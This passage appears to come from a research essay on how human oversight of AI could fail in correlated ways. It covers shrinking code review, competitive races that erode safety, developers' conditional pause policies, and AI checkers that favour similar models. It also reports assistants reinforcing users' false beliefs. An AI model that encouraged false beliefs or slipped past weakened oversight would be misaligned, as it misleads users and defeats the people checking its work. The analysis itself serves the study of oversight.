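| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that a human approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
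| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and roughly doubled the number they approved without comment.

The totals and shares together show how both sides of an argument about this company could be right. The number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two thirds, so its people were doing more careful checking. But the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

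He and colleagues conclude that code quality did not drop suddenly, but they warn that their measures miss defects that take longer to surface and code that becomes harder to maintain. The share of pull requests that merged drifted down from 91% to 85%, which they regard as essentially flat, and the share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. The merge rate is weak evidence of quality, because a reviewer who approves everything also produces a high merge rate. The rate of reversals is better evidence, since careless review should let through more code that somebody later has to remove.

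The data fit two explanations. Much of the old review may have been unnecessary, so the company lost little by dropping it, or the harm may take longer than ten months to appear. Either way, it would be a stretch to call this an irreversible loss of control, because the company can still undo changes and could order its engineers to read more code tomorrow if it accepted slower output. It seems to have lost some of its will to check the code and perhaps some familiarity with it, though nobody measured that familiarity.

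He and colleagues also found that reviewers did not approve AI-written code more readily than other code. They compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review, drew about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging. People seem to have run short of time for all code, not just AI-written code. The longer delay alongside the silent approvals also shows that waiting time is a poor measure of how long somebody spends reading.

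The company provided AI tools without spending limits and had a public target to meet, so He and colleagues treat their productivity estimates as an upper bound rather than an industry average. The company's review habits may be just as unusual.

Evidence from other projects is less uniform. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations, many of them prominent AI developers. By the end of the period, 17% of pull requests showed signs of AI authorship. Humans consistently reviewed about 80% of the others, and the median gap in review rates between AI and non-AI pull requests was 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific people account for it.

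The same paper looks separately at contributors it calls "fleet operators". Humans reviewed only about 50% of their pull requests in early 2024, before tools that could write whole pull requests came into use, and the share later fell below 30%. Among repositories that stayed active throughout, it fell only to about 40%, so some of the decline comes from new projects with looser review habits and not from people abandoning old habits. But if a few people with many AI agents come to write most of the code, the average contributor's review rate will no longer be a useful guide to how much code anyone has checked.

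Results for open-source projects also conflict. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a human with AI were closed without explicit review, and that developers with little ownership of a project got theirs approved faster and with less scrutiny than its core members did. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five AI agents it studied attracted more comments than human ones, even though those from all five merged faster. It suggests that they may have merged faster because the changes were smaller and more focused, so speed alone doesn't show that reviewers were careless.

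Together, these studies suggest that human review can decline quickly when AI raises the amount of work to review, at least in some organisations. They don't show that this has happened throughout the software industry, and other industries may differ. Hospitals, for example, have stronger reasons to keep checking than software companies do, because they can't undo an operation, while a software change can be reversed fairly easily.

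### The state

Governments depend on people to provide money, use force and apply the law day to day. Kulveit and colleagues describe how AI could weaken each form of dependence.

If AI systems produced most of a country's output, most of its tax revenue would come from the profits they generated, so the government would lose much less revenue by neglecting its citizens.

Soldiers and police officers come from the population, so a government that treats people badly enough risks its own forces turning against it or standing aside while others do. Automating the security forces would remove that risk, along with the chance that someone refuses an order. AI surveillance might also let a government break up a protest movement before it could gather. How quickly these checks on government weaken will depend partly on who designs the systems, since machines could in principle be designed to refuse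 unlawful orders.

Officials and judges use discretion when they apply the law to individual people. A benefits officer, for example, may notice that a strict reading of a form would produce an absurd result, and find a way round it. If AI systems both draft and interpret laws, this discretion could shrink. Laws could also become so complicated that citizens need an AI system to understand them.

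#### Do states that don't need taxes ignore their citizens?

Rentier states, especially oil producers, are the best available test of the argument about taxes. Political scientists have debated for decades whether oil money makes governments less answerable to their people.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Those that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he controlled for income and several other differences. He found some support for three explanations: low taxes and generous spending reduced the demand for accountability, oil money paid for stronger security forces, and oil wealth did not bring the social changes that often accompany democracy, such as a move into industrial and service jobs. The first two resemble what Kulveit and colleagues expect from AI.

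Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that comparisons between countries can mislead. A country with a long history of weak institutions may end up both autocratic and dependent on oil, because few other industries have grown there, without oil having caused the autocracy. So they built historical datasets, some reaching back to the nineteenth century, and compared countries with their own past. Increases in reliance on natural resources were not associated with moves towards autocracy, and in many of their tests the association was slightly in the opposite direction.

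In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) replied that such long periods conceal a change in the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Afterwards, many governments took over the industry and received the money directly. It was in this later period that oil wealth made transitions to democracy less likely.

The evidence is mixed and seems to support the theory only under certain conditions. Money that goes straight to an autocratic ruler may help that ruler stay in power, but there is much less reason to think that new revenue turns an established democracy into an autocracy. Norway, for example, was a democracy before it found oil and remained one afterwards.

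If a legislature taxes private AI companies, the government still has to bargain with them, although there may be only a handful and they may want very different things than the public does. If a ruler owns the AI systems, the situation looks more like an oil state after nationalisation. Haber and Menaldo's results give some reason to expect that courts, parties and habits of compromise would outlast a change in the tax base. But oil states still need human officials and soldiers, so they are evidence only about the part of the argument that concerns taxes.

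#### What governments already delegate

Some governments publish lists of how they use AI. Federal agencies in the United States must produce regular inventories, and those for 2024 listed more than 1,700 uses, over twice as many as the year before. The number is likely to be higher today. *Who's in Charge?* cites a 2025 report that members of Britain's House of Commons appear to use AI assistants to help write speeches.

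An inventory is a good start, but a simple count gives a tool that transcribes meetings the same weight as one that helps decide who gets a visa. To know whether officials remain in charge, we would want to know how many of the software's recommendations they reject, how long they have for each case, and whether the office could process a month's cases without the software. No public record seems to cover these things across a whole government. The gap is probably worst for armies and intelligence agencies, because they keep so much secret, and their automation would also matter most.

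Kulveit and colleagues suggest a few other political indicators, including the complexity of legislation and how well democratic procedures still influence outcomes. Complexity would be easy to measure but hard to interpret, because human lawyers made tax codes unreadable to most people long before AI. A sudden jump after a parliament started drafting laws with AI would be more informative than the level of complexity.

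### Culture

People have so far made, spread and chosen cultural products themselves, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over some of this work. AI systems can write stories and songs cheaply and tailor them to one person, recommend what people see, and serve as friends, therapists and romantic partners with unlimited patience. If many cultural products reached people only through AI systems, works that are easy for those systems to process and repeat might spread at the expense of works that people would value more.

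Kulveit and colleagues' early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and those texts became training data for later models. They say that unrelated models, including Meta's Llama 3.1, would take on a similar personality after a few lines of prompting. AI systems did help to preserve this cultural pattern, but it spread because human readers found it fascinating, so it doesn't show that a pattern can thrive without a human audience.

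We also have to decide whether to measure human culture by its quantity or its share of all culture. Kulveit and colleagues compare a possible future to the present situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before, but whose cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live. Human writers could likewise produce more and better books than ever and still supply a shrinking fraction of what people read.

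Researchers have estimated how much published text AI helped to write, usually by looking for words that became unusually common after chatbots appeared. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* that by late 2024 AI had written or modified about 18% of the text in consumer complaints about financial companies, up to 24% in corporate press releases and about 14% in United Nations press releases. Kobak and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* that authors had used AI on at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024.

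These estimates are about two years old, and such methods tend to miss text that people have edited carefully, so the present shares are probably higher. They are still weak evidence about influence. A tenant or customer who gets AI help with a complaint has delegated the wording, and may well end up with more power over the company than if she had complained without help. A newspaper that let AI choose its stories would have delegated much more, even if humans wrote every word. Text analysis can't detect that kind of delegation or show how much AI-written text people read.

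#### What 1.5 million conversations show

*Who's in Charge?* looked more directly at whether people keep their own judgement when they use AI. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they had one AI model screen out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rate the rest from "none" to "severe". When they compared these ratings with human ones, over 95% fell within one level.

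The ratings covered three ways a conversation could reduce someone's control over their own life. The assistant might encourage a false picture of reality, for instance by agreeing that the user's neighbours are spying on them. The user might let the assistant make moral judgements for them, or let it take over decisions and actions that express their values, such as deciding what to write to a partner. In most cases the researchers could only assess the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what the person did next.

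Severe cases were rare. The most common type, distortion of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two were rarer, though each occurred more often than once in 10,000. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in a personal crisis. The researchers calculate that 100 million conversations a day would still include about 76,000 with severe potential for distorting someone's view of reality.

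The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have acted on a false belief, and in 0.018% they appeared to regret sending a message the assistant had drafted. The researchers found no clear case in which a user had taken on a moral judgement that wasn't their own. These figures are probably too low, since few people go back to tell a chatbot that it harmed them.

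These averages combine subjects with very different rates. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three problems, compared with about 5% on healthcare or on society and culture and under 1% on software development. Software made up roughly 40% of conversations, which pulls the overall rate down. The rates for personal and social subjects matter more than the overall rate to anyone worried about culture.

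The study also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The proportion with moderate or severe potential rose over that period, including within the subjects where it was already highest. This may be a real trend, or the people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss their problems. The researchers say they can't attribute the rise to any one cause.

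The results have two other limitations. They come from a single company's assistant, and other assistants behave differently and attract different users. The researchers also looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't see whether the same person came back every day for a year and gradually stopped deciding things alone. That pattern would matter most for gradual disempowerment, and finding it would require a study that followed individuals, with their consent.

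The study counted losing a skill to AI as disempowerment only if the person needed that skill to see the world accurately or to act on their values. The researchers give the example of someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but owns a GPS device, whom they wouldn't count as disempowered. This standard makes sense for an individual but less sense for a society, which may need somebody to remember how to navigate by the stars if the satellites fail. A society could therefore lose a great deal of skill collectively even if few individuals count as disempowered.

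Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems also got a higher share of positive ratings than average. Ratings were lower than average where users had visibly acted against their own values, often with regret, but higher than average where users had come to believe something false. People who hold a false belief usually don't know it, so a company that relied on user ratings to find this problem would probably miss it.

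## Tracing competitive pressure as a common cause

The software company whose staff reviewed a shrinking share of its code was trying to double its output. Many other companies want to double theirs, and most have rivals with the same goal. This makes competitive pressure the most obvious candidate for a common cause of oversight failures.

Competition can make failures of oversight correlated in three ways. The same incentive to drop oversight may reach many firms and governments at once. Each rival that drops oversight may make it harder for the rest to keep it. And institutions that keep oversight may lose influence to those that don't, even if none of them changes its policy. A safeguard against one of these effects may do nothing about another. For example, a principled owner can keep oversight despite the incentive and her rivals' choices, but her firm could still shrink until it has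 little influence.

### The same incentive in many places

Suppose a human reviewer costs an insurer $2 per claim and an AI system costs $0.10. Every insurer can make that saving from the day the system goes on sale. An insurer in Canada and another in Japan might both drop human review in the same year, even if they never compete for a customer, because the AI system's lower price is a common cause of both decisions.

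Competition makes the saving harder to refuse, and Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons it could be large. A firm can copy an AI system for the cost of computing, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers pay taxes and social security contributions on their staff and must follow minimum-wage and safety rules, but few comparable costs apply to AI. Investors can see these differences too, so a manager who wants to keep her reviewers may lose investment to a competitor who has none.

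Governments have a similar incentive. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that states must maintain their own strength because no higher authority will protect them, and that the ability to automate labour could become the source of economic competitiveness. On this view, a government could feel pressure to automate even if it doesn't want to dominate anyone.

*Technological Change and the International System* finds that, over the past two hundred years, countries adopted new technologies faster when power was less concentrated in a few states. It attributes this to leaders' fear of attack or coercion. This is decent evidence that competition can speed up adoption in many countries at once. It doesn't show that countries adopt technology carelessly, since a government can build railways quickly and still inspect them for safety.

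A shared incentive also doesn't make everyone act at the same time. In the McKinsey survey, large organisations were almost twice as likely as small ones to be scaling AI agents, and Armstrong and Shah found managers using the same technology in very different ways. Firms differ in their costs, customers and owners. If nothing else connected them, their failures would probably be correlated but spread over many years, which would give slower firms time to learn from faster ones.

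### Waiting for a rival to go first

Firms also watch each other. A bank may keep human loan officers while all its competitors do, then dismiss them once several competitors offer cheaper loans without them.

Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) provided a simple way to analyse such decisions. Each person has a threshold, the number or proportion of others who must act before the benefits of acting begin to exceed the costs for that person. His main example was a riot, where joining gets safer as the crowd grows, but he suggested the model could also apply to strikes, migration and the adoption of new technology.

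Suppose ten firms all supervise their AI systems. One will drop oversight whatever the others do, another will drop it once one rival has, another once two rivals have, and so on up to nine. The first firm drops oversight, which leads the second to do so, then the third, until all ten have dropped it.

If the firm that would have followed a single rival waits for two instead, the thresholds become 0, 2, 2, 3 and so on up to 9. The first firm still drops oversight, but the other nine keep theirs indefinitely, because each is waiting for at least two rivals to drop it and only one has.

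In general, let r(t) be the proportion of firms that have dropped oversight by round t, and F(x) the proportion whose threshold is x or lower. Then r(t+1) = F(r(t)), and the process stops when r no longer changes.

In Granovetter's version, a hundred people are in a square, and the same small change reduces the number of rioters from a hundred to one. He remarks that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although the two crowds are almost identical. The same mistake is easy to make with firms. If each of ten firms would drop oversight as soon as one rival did, but none will go first, all ten will look responsible. A regulator could inspect them every year and learn nothing about how quickly they would follow a rival that dropped it.

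Thresholds can also create very strong correlation. Suppose the second firm's threshold is equally likely to be 1 or 2, and the other thresholds stay as they were. Then there is a 50% chance that all ten firms drop oversight, and otherwise only the first does. The first firm is certain to drop oversight, and each of the other nine has a 50% chance of doing so. If those nine chances were independent, the probability that at least eight of the ten firms dropped oversight would be about 9%. The thresholds raise it to 50% without making any single firm more likely to drop oversight.

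The gap that saves the nine firms may be unreliable, though. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) point out that people in Granovetter's model never act early by mistake or on a whim. Macy and Evtushenko let each person's probability of acting rise smoothly as the number of others acting approaches the threshold, and also let people change their minds afterwards. With a little of this randomness, the large differences between almost identical groups mostly disappeared. Sometimes a cascade began even in a group that had seemed to lack enough people willing to start one.

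As a rough estimate for the ten firms, their formula gives each firm waiting for a second rival about a 12% chance of dropping oversight early in any round, at the lower of their two main noise settings. There are two such firms, so at least one would more likely than not drop oversight within three rounds, provided the first firm doesn't restore its own in the meantime. A new chief executive or a bad quarter could easily cause that much randomness.

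None of these studies measured how firms decide to supervise AI, and nobody seems to know the real thresholds. The model also assumes that each departure makes others more likely to follow. Sometimes it may make them less likely to, because the last bank with human loan officers could attract every customer who wants one.

### A race in which everyone cuts safety

Oversight can also decline gradually. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this with several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. The model is about a sudden disaster, but it shows how careful people can end up taking risks that none of them wants.

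The model assigns each team a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team gets a payoff of 1 from its own success and 0 from a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

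In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose one of n teams lowers its safety s by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, so its expected payoff rises by εse/µ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the change makes disaster more likely by ε, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = µ/(en). If µ/(en) is greater than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en).

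If µ is 1, the formula gives these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 60% |

All the teams would prefer that everyone be careful. But when the others are careful, each team can improve its chances by being slightly less careful. The others do the same, and precautions fall until a further cut would no longer be worth the danger.

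Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that more information increased the risk. With an enmity of 1 and µ still at 1, letting teams know their own capability raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67% for two teams, and from 80% to 83% for five. Letting them know everyone's capability has the same effect at these values. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to skimp on safety, and a leader with a rival close behind risks losing the race by being careful. This counts against the hope that openness will calm a race, although they also suggest that sharing discoveries might reduce enmity.

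The teams' choices move together, which matters for oversight failures. When the teams don't know their capabilities, they all choose the same safety level, so an extra competitor or a rise in enmity lowers everyone's precautions at once.

But ordinary markets have no finish line, and a hammer manufacturer probably doesn't think a rival's success is nearly as bad as a catastrophe. If enmity is only 0.1, five teams choose complete safety, and it takes twenty to bring the chance of disaster back to 50%. The model therefore gives more reason to worry about hostile states or very crowded markets than about a few companies that mildly dislike each other.

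### Losing ground without giving in

So far the danger has been that overseers give in. Like the shrinking holdout countries, they can also become irrelevant without doing so.

Suppose supervised and unsupervised firms each have half of a market, and the supervised firms grow by 5% a year while the unsupervised firms grow by 10%. After 20 years the supervised firms have about 28% of the market, and after 50 years they have about 9%. By then, selection has moved most of the market's decisions to unsupervised firms, even though the supervised firms are more than eleven times their original size and none of their managers has stopped checking.

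The result depends heavily on the gap in growth rates. If the supervised firms grew by 9% a year instead, they would still have about 39% of the market after 50 years. Oversight must therefore slow growth substantially and for a long time, or selection will be too slow to matter much compared with everything else that happens in half a century.

Owning a great deal at the start protects people only partially. David Duvenaud, who helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but still mostly missed out on the new wealth. The rest of the economy outgrew its estates without anyone having to confiscate them. Duvenaud thinks people who live on income from an automated economy could end up in a similar position.

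Countries may face selection too. *Institutional selection in international relations* (Spruyt, 1994) describes how territorial states, city-states and leagues of cities competed in Europe from the end of the Middle Ages. By the middle of the seventeenth century, territorial states had become dominant. Spruyt argues that this was because they were better at stopping free riding, lowering the costs of trade and making commitments on behalf of their people. The process was very slow and incomplete. Singapore, a city-state, is doing well, partly because modern states rarely conquer each other.

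MacInnes and colleagues (2024), as Kulveit and colleagues summarise them, argue that competitive pressure strongly influences how far states support human flourishing. In their phrase, "what is effective becomes mandatory". A technology that seems beneficial could therefore leave people worse off by making unequal societies more competitive. If AI replaced workers and soldiers, for example, competition might favour countries that spent less on their citizens.

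Kulveit and colleagues suggest that if some countries hold out, giving up the economic benefits of AI to keep human control, the most powerful economies may be the ones whose people have the least influence.

### Why one refusal may not be enough

Andrew Critch put these effects together in 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. An agent-agnostic process is one that continues regardless of who carries out each step. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. If someone else takes the lead, they still go to the same restaurant.

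Critch then tells several versions of his production web story, and people lose control in all of them. Companies automate their managers first in one version and their engineers first in another. In one version, banks are too slow for the automated companies, which switch to digital currencies, while in another some banks automate themselves to keep the business. Governments demand detailed reports, but a few countries offer looser rules, attract the companies and boom. Stricter countries loosen their own rules or fall behind.

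He describes competitive pressure as a control loop, like a thermostat that turns on the heating when someone opens a window. If one company refuses to automate, others take its customers, and the economy as a whole automates almost as fast as before.

Estimating the joint probability of these failures therefore requires knowing whether anyone could replace an overseer who refuses, as well as how likely each overseer is to refuse. Ten banks that each have a 50% chance of refusing offer very little protection if any one of them can serve all the customers. A refusal by the only supplier of an essential part could matter much more.

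Critch's stories show how such a process could work but don't establish how likely it is. They also depend on the assumption that keeping humans in control would make a company substantially less competitive. A fully automated company might compete just as well while following its human shareholders' instructions and paying them the profits. If so, competition would force companies to automate without forcing people to give up control. The argument is strongest where people would have to slow a company down to understand what it was doing.

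Critch thinks the process can be stopped. He recommends reducing competitive pressure and finding ways for institutions to cooperate more. He notes that it can be easier to persuade a whole group not to go to a restaurant than to persuade one person to stay behind. Similarly, it could be easier to get ten firms to keep oversight through a law that binds them all than to persuade one firm to keep it alone.

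### Promises to pause

AI developers have written down how they would respond to rivals, which is an unusually direct test of whether thresholds exist. Pausing development is also one of the strongest forms of oversight a developer has.

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development of more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

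Anthropic wasn't the only developer to make its safeguards depend on others, and its earlier policy already had a narrower exception:

| Policy | What a rival would have to do | What the developer could then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards | Lower its own required safeguards, while acknowledging the overall risk and pressing the US government to regulate |
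| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Decline to adopt similar protections | Reconsider whether to adopt its own |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its requirements, after confirming the change in risk and announcing the adjustment |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Be close enough that Anthropic has no significant lead | Continue development |

These clauses are good evidence that developers' commitments are correlated. OpenAI's clause seems the hardest to trigger by accident, because it requires a specific release and a public announcement. As Semafor describes it, Anthropic's newer condition is easier to meet, since a rival only has to catch up.

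The case for such clauses is reasonable. If a careful developer stops and a careless one continues, the world may be no safer, and the careful developer loses influence over what happens next. But every developer can reason this way about the others. Each then commits to stop only if the others do, and possibly none of them stops.

The policies show that rivals' conduct affects what developers will promise, but they don't show that competition always prevents restraint. A company might act differently from its written policy, or blame competition for a change it wanted for other reasons. Both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work after safety incidents in the summer and autumn of 2026.

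### The European Union's delay

Governments are a second test case. Duvenaud told Wiblin that he expected politicians to promise to keep humans in the loop, but that whichever party won would find the policy too costly to implement.

The European Union's AI Act, which the European Parliament passed in March 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide whom to hire or who gets a loan. People must be able to understand what such a system is doing, override it and stop it. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for most listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, delayed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

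The European Commission gave largely practical reasons when it proposed the delay in November 2025. The technical standards companies needed to comply were late, and some countries had not yet set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. The proposal was also part of a wider effort to simplify regulation and make European businesses more competitive. ECAEF's commentary *The battle for AI sovereignty* attributes the softening of the Act to competitive pressure and lobbying by the United States.

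Both explanations are probably partly right. Standards can be late even without competitive pressure, and it would be strange to fine companies for breaking rules before the standards explaining them were finished. But the Commission could have put more effort into finishing the standards, and worries about competitiveness made delay an easier choice. We can't tell from the official reasons and the commentary how much each factor contributed.

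The delay fits Duvenaud's prediction only loosely. The EU postponed the duties by 12 to 16 months without repealing them, and the same law added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. A second delay in 2027, after the standards were ready, would be much stronger evidence that competition had overridden the original policy.

### When competition rewards oversight

Competition can reward caution as well as punish it. An airline with frequent crashes loses passengers, and its insurer raises its premiums or refuses to cover it. If a hospital's AI system injures patients, the hospital may have to compensate them. A company that pays for good oversight could therefore grow faster than one that doesn't. Critch acknowledges that races to the top have happened before, and that competition probably works differently in different industries.

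A similar argument applies to countries. *International Trade and Institutional Change* (Levchenko, 2010) models countries whose institutions, such as contract enforcement and investor protection, affect which goods they can profitably export. If trading partners have the same technology, opening trade forces both to improve their institutions. The result may not hold if one country has much better AI than the other, and good contract enforcement isn't the same as human control of AI. Still, it suggests that competition between countries doesn't always lower their standards.

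*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) goes further and calls the choice between national security and regulation a false one. It argues that governance lets countries develop powerful technologies while managing the risks, and cites nuclear power and biotechnology as fields where rules supported lasting leadership. Nuclear power is a slightly odd example, because many people in the industry blame regulation for how few reactors the United States has built. Even if the argument is right, governments may all drop oversight if they wrongly think it will make them lose. That shared mistake would also be a common cause, though evidence could correct it more easily than it could change a real competitive disadvantage.

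Oversight saves a firm money when it costs less than the losses it prevents, counting only the losses the firm would have to bear. In the market where unsupervised firms grow by 10% a year and supervised firms by 5%, the supervised firms would keep their share if accidents shrank the unsupervised firms by about 4.5% each year. If the unsupervised firms paid for only half the damage they caused, accidents would have to do twice as much damage to have the same effect.

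Competition is most likely to protect oversight when failures are frequent, visible and easy to trace, and when the firm responsible has to pay for them. Customers must also be able to tell good oversight from reassuring advertising. Insurance helps under similar conditions, because insurers need some history of losses to set their prices. Where harm is rare, delayed or spread across millions of people, a firm that saves money by dropping oversight will usually outcompete those that keep it.

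Liability also provides less protection as AI improves. Suppose the reviewers at the insurer discussed earlier, who cost $2 per claim, catch half of all wrong decisions, and each one they miss costs the company $100. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, reviewing a claim saves $2.50 on average, so the reviewers are worth paying. If the error rate falls to 1%, they save only 50 cents per claim. The company would then save money by dismissing them, and its customers might have no complaint.

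Gradual disempowerment is an especially hard case because the harm may be lost influence, with no injury or wrong decision to sue over. A customer can demand compensation for a rejected claim, but not for her share of society's reduced ability to run insurance without AI. Competition could therefore reward firms for checking that their AI systems work, while giving them very little reason to keep people who could take over from those systems.

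## Checking whether overseers depend on the same AI systems

Suppose a bank's lending software starts rejecting good applicants for a reason nobody intended. A regulator, an auditor and a newspaper each investigate and find nothing wrong. Their three reports would be much weaker evidence that the software works properly if all three organisations had used the same AI model to read the bank's records, and that model couldn't detect the problem.

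Competitive pressure can make overseers stop checking, but overseers that rely on the same AI systems can all miss the same problem while still checking in good faith. This can happen even if they have nothing else in common and each picked its model only because it was cheap and accurate.

### The monoculture argument

Farmers who all plant the same variety of a crop can lose everything to a single disease. Computer security researchers have long made the same point about machines that run the same software. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) applied the comparison formally to decisions, and much of the later work on AI models builds on their argument. They showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even without a shock like a crop disease, and even if it is more accurate than the people it replaces.

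In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm that a single vendor offers to both. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate who is still available. Human evaluators make independent mistakes, while the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking, including its mistakes.

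In a simplified example, one candidate is outstanding and the others are equally ordinary. A human evaluator spots the outstanding candidate 60% of the time, and the algorithm spots her 80% of the time.

| Method | Each firm's chance of hiring her | Chance that one of them does |
|---|---|---|
| Both use human evaluators | 42% | 84% |
| Only one uses the algorithm | 56% with it, 36% without it | 92% |
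| Both use the algorithm | 40% | 80% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and end up slightly worse off than if neither had. The shared algorithm gives a candidate only one chance to be noticed, instead of the two she had with separate human evaluators.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate human evaluators are, some more accurate algorithm has this effect if two conditions hold. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's top candidate must be better on average than its runner-up. The firm that hires second must also do better when the first firm uses a less accurate ranking.

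The example also applies to two inspectors looking for the same fraud. The last column then gives the chance that at least one of them finds it. One human and one algorithm do best. Two humans do better than a shared algorithm here, but a shared algorithm that found 90% of frauds would beat them.

The loss in the example is small, which may be typical. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring model and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a "grave risk" to overall welfare. The paper leaves open how large the loss could be in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model.

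### How often different models make the same mistake

Overseers can choose between many AI models, which would help if different models made different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this on over 350 language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They counted how often two models had picked the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

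In one set of results, covering 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models both answered a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In another set, covering 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

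Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and designs differed. This makes shared errors harder for overseers to avoid, because they will usually want the most accurate models they can get.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When the firms used a variety of language models to rank real résumés, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, so we can't count them all as mistakes. But applying to more firms helped applicants much less than it would have if the firms had judged independently.

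Random guessing is a weak baseline, though. Many people who don't know the capital of Australia say Sydney without having copied each other. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that agreement on wrong answers depends partly on how attractive those answers are. The 60% figure therefore reflects the questions as well as the models. Two AI inspectors misled by the same attractive wrong answer still both miss the problem, but replacing one of them with a person helps only if people aren't misled by it too.

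*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the errors rise and fall together exactly. For human forecasters, it cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 from earlier research. The comparison is rough because the people answered different questions, but the gap is large.

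### AI systems that check other AI systems

A company might use one AI model to write a report, and its regulator might use another to check the report. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when the two models are similar.

They measured similarity with a score that removes the agreement we would expect by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

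Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would give the same answer about 81% of the time, almost always because both were right. If they instead agree on 90% of questions, their similarity score is about 0.46, where 0 means they agree no more often than independent models would. The full version of the score also uses the probability each model assigns to every option.

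Nine models then judged other models' written answers to 8,707 questions without seeing an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, even after Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy. For example, one large Qwen model marked a smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and a large Llama model right 67% of the time, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% versus 41%). An AI checker may therefore approve a mistake because it would have made the same one.

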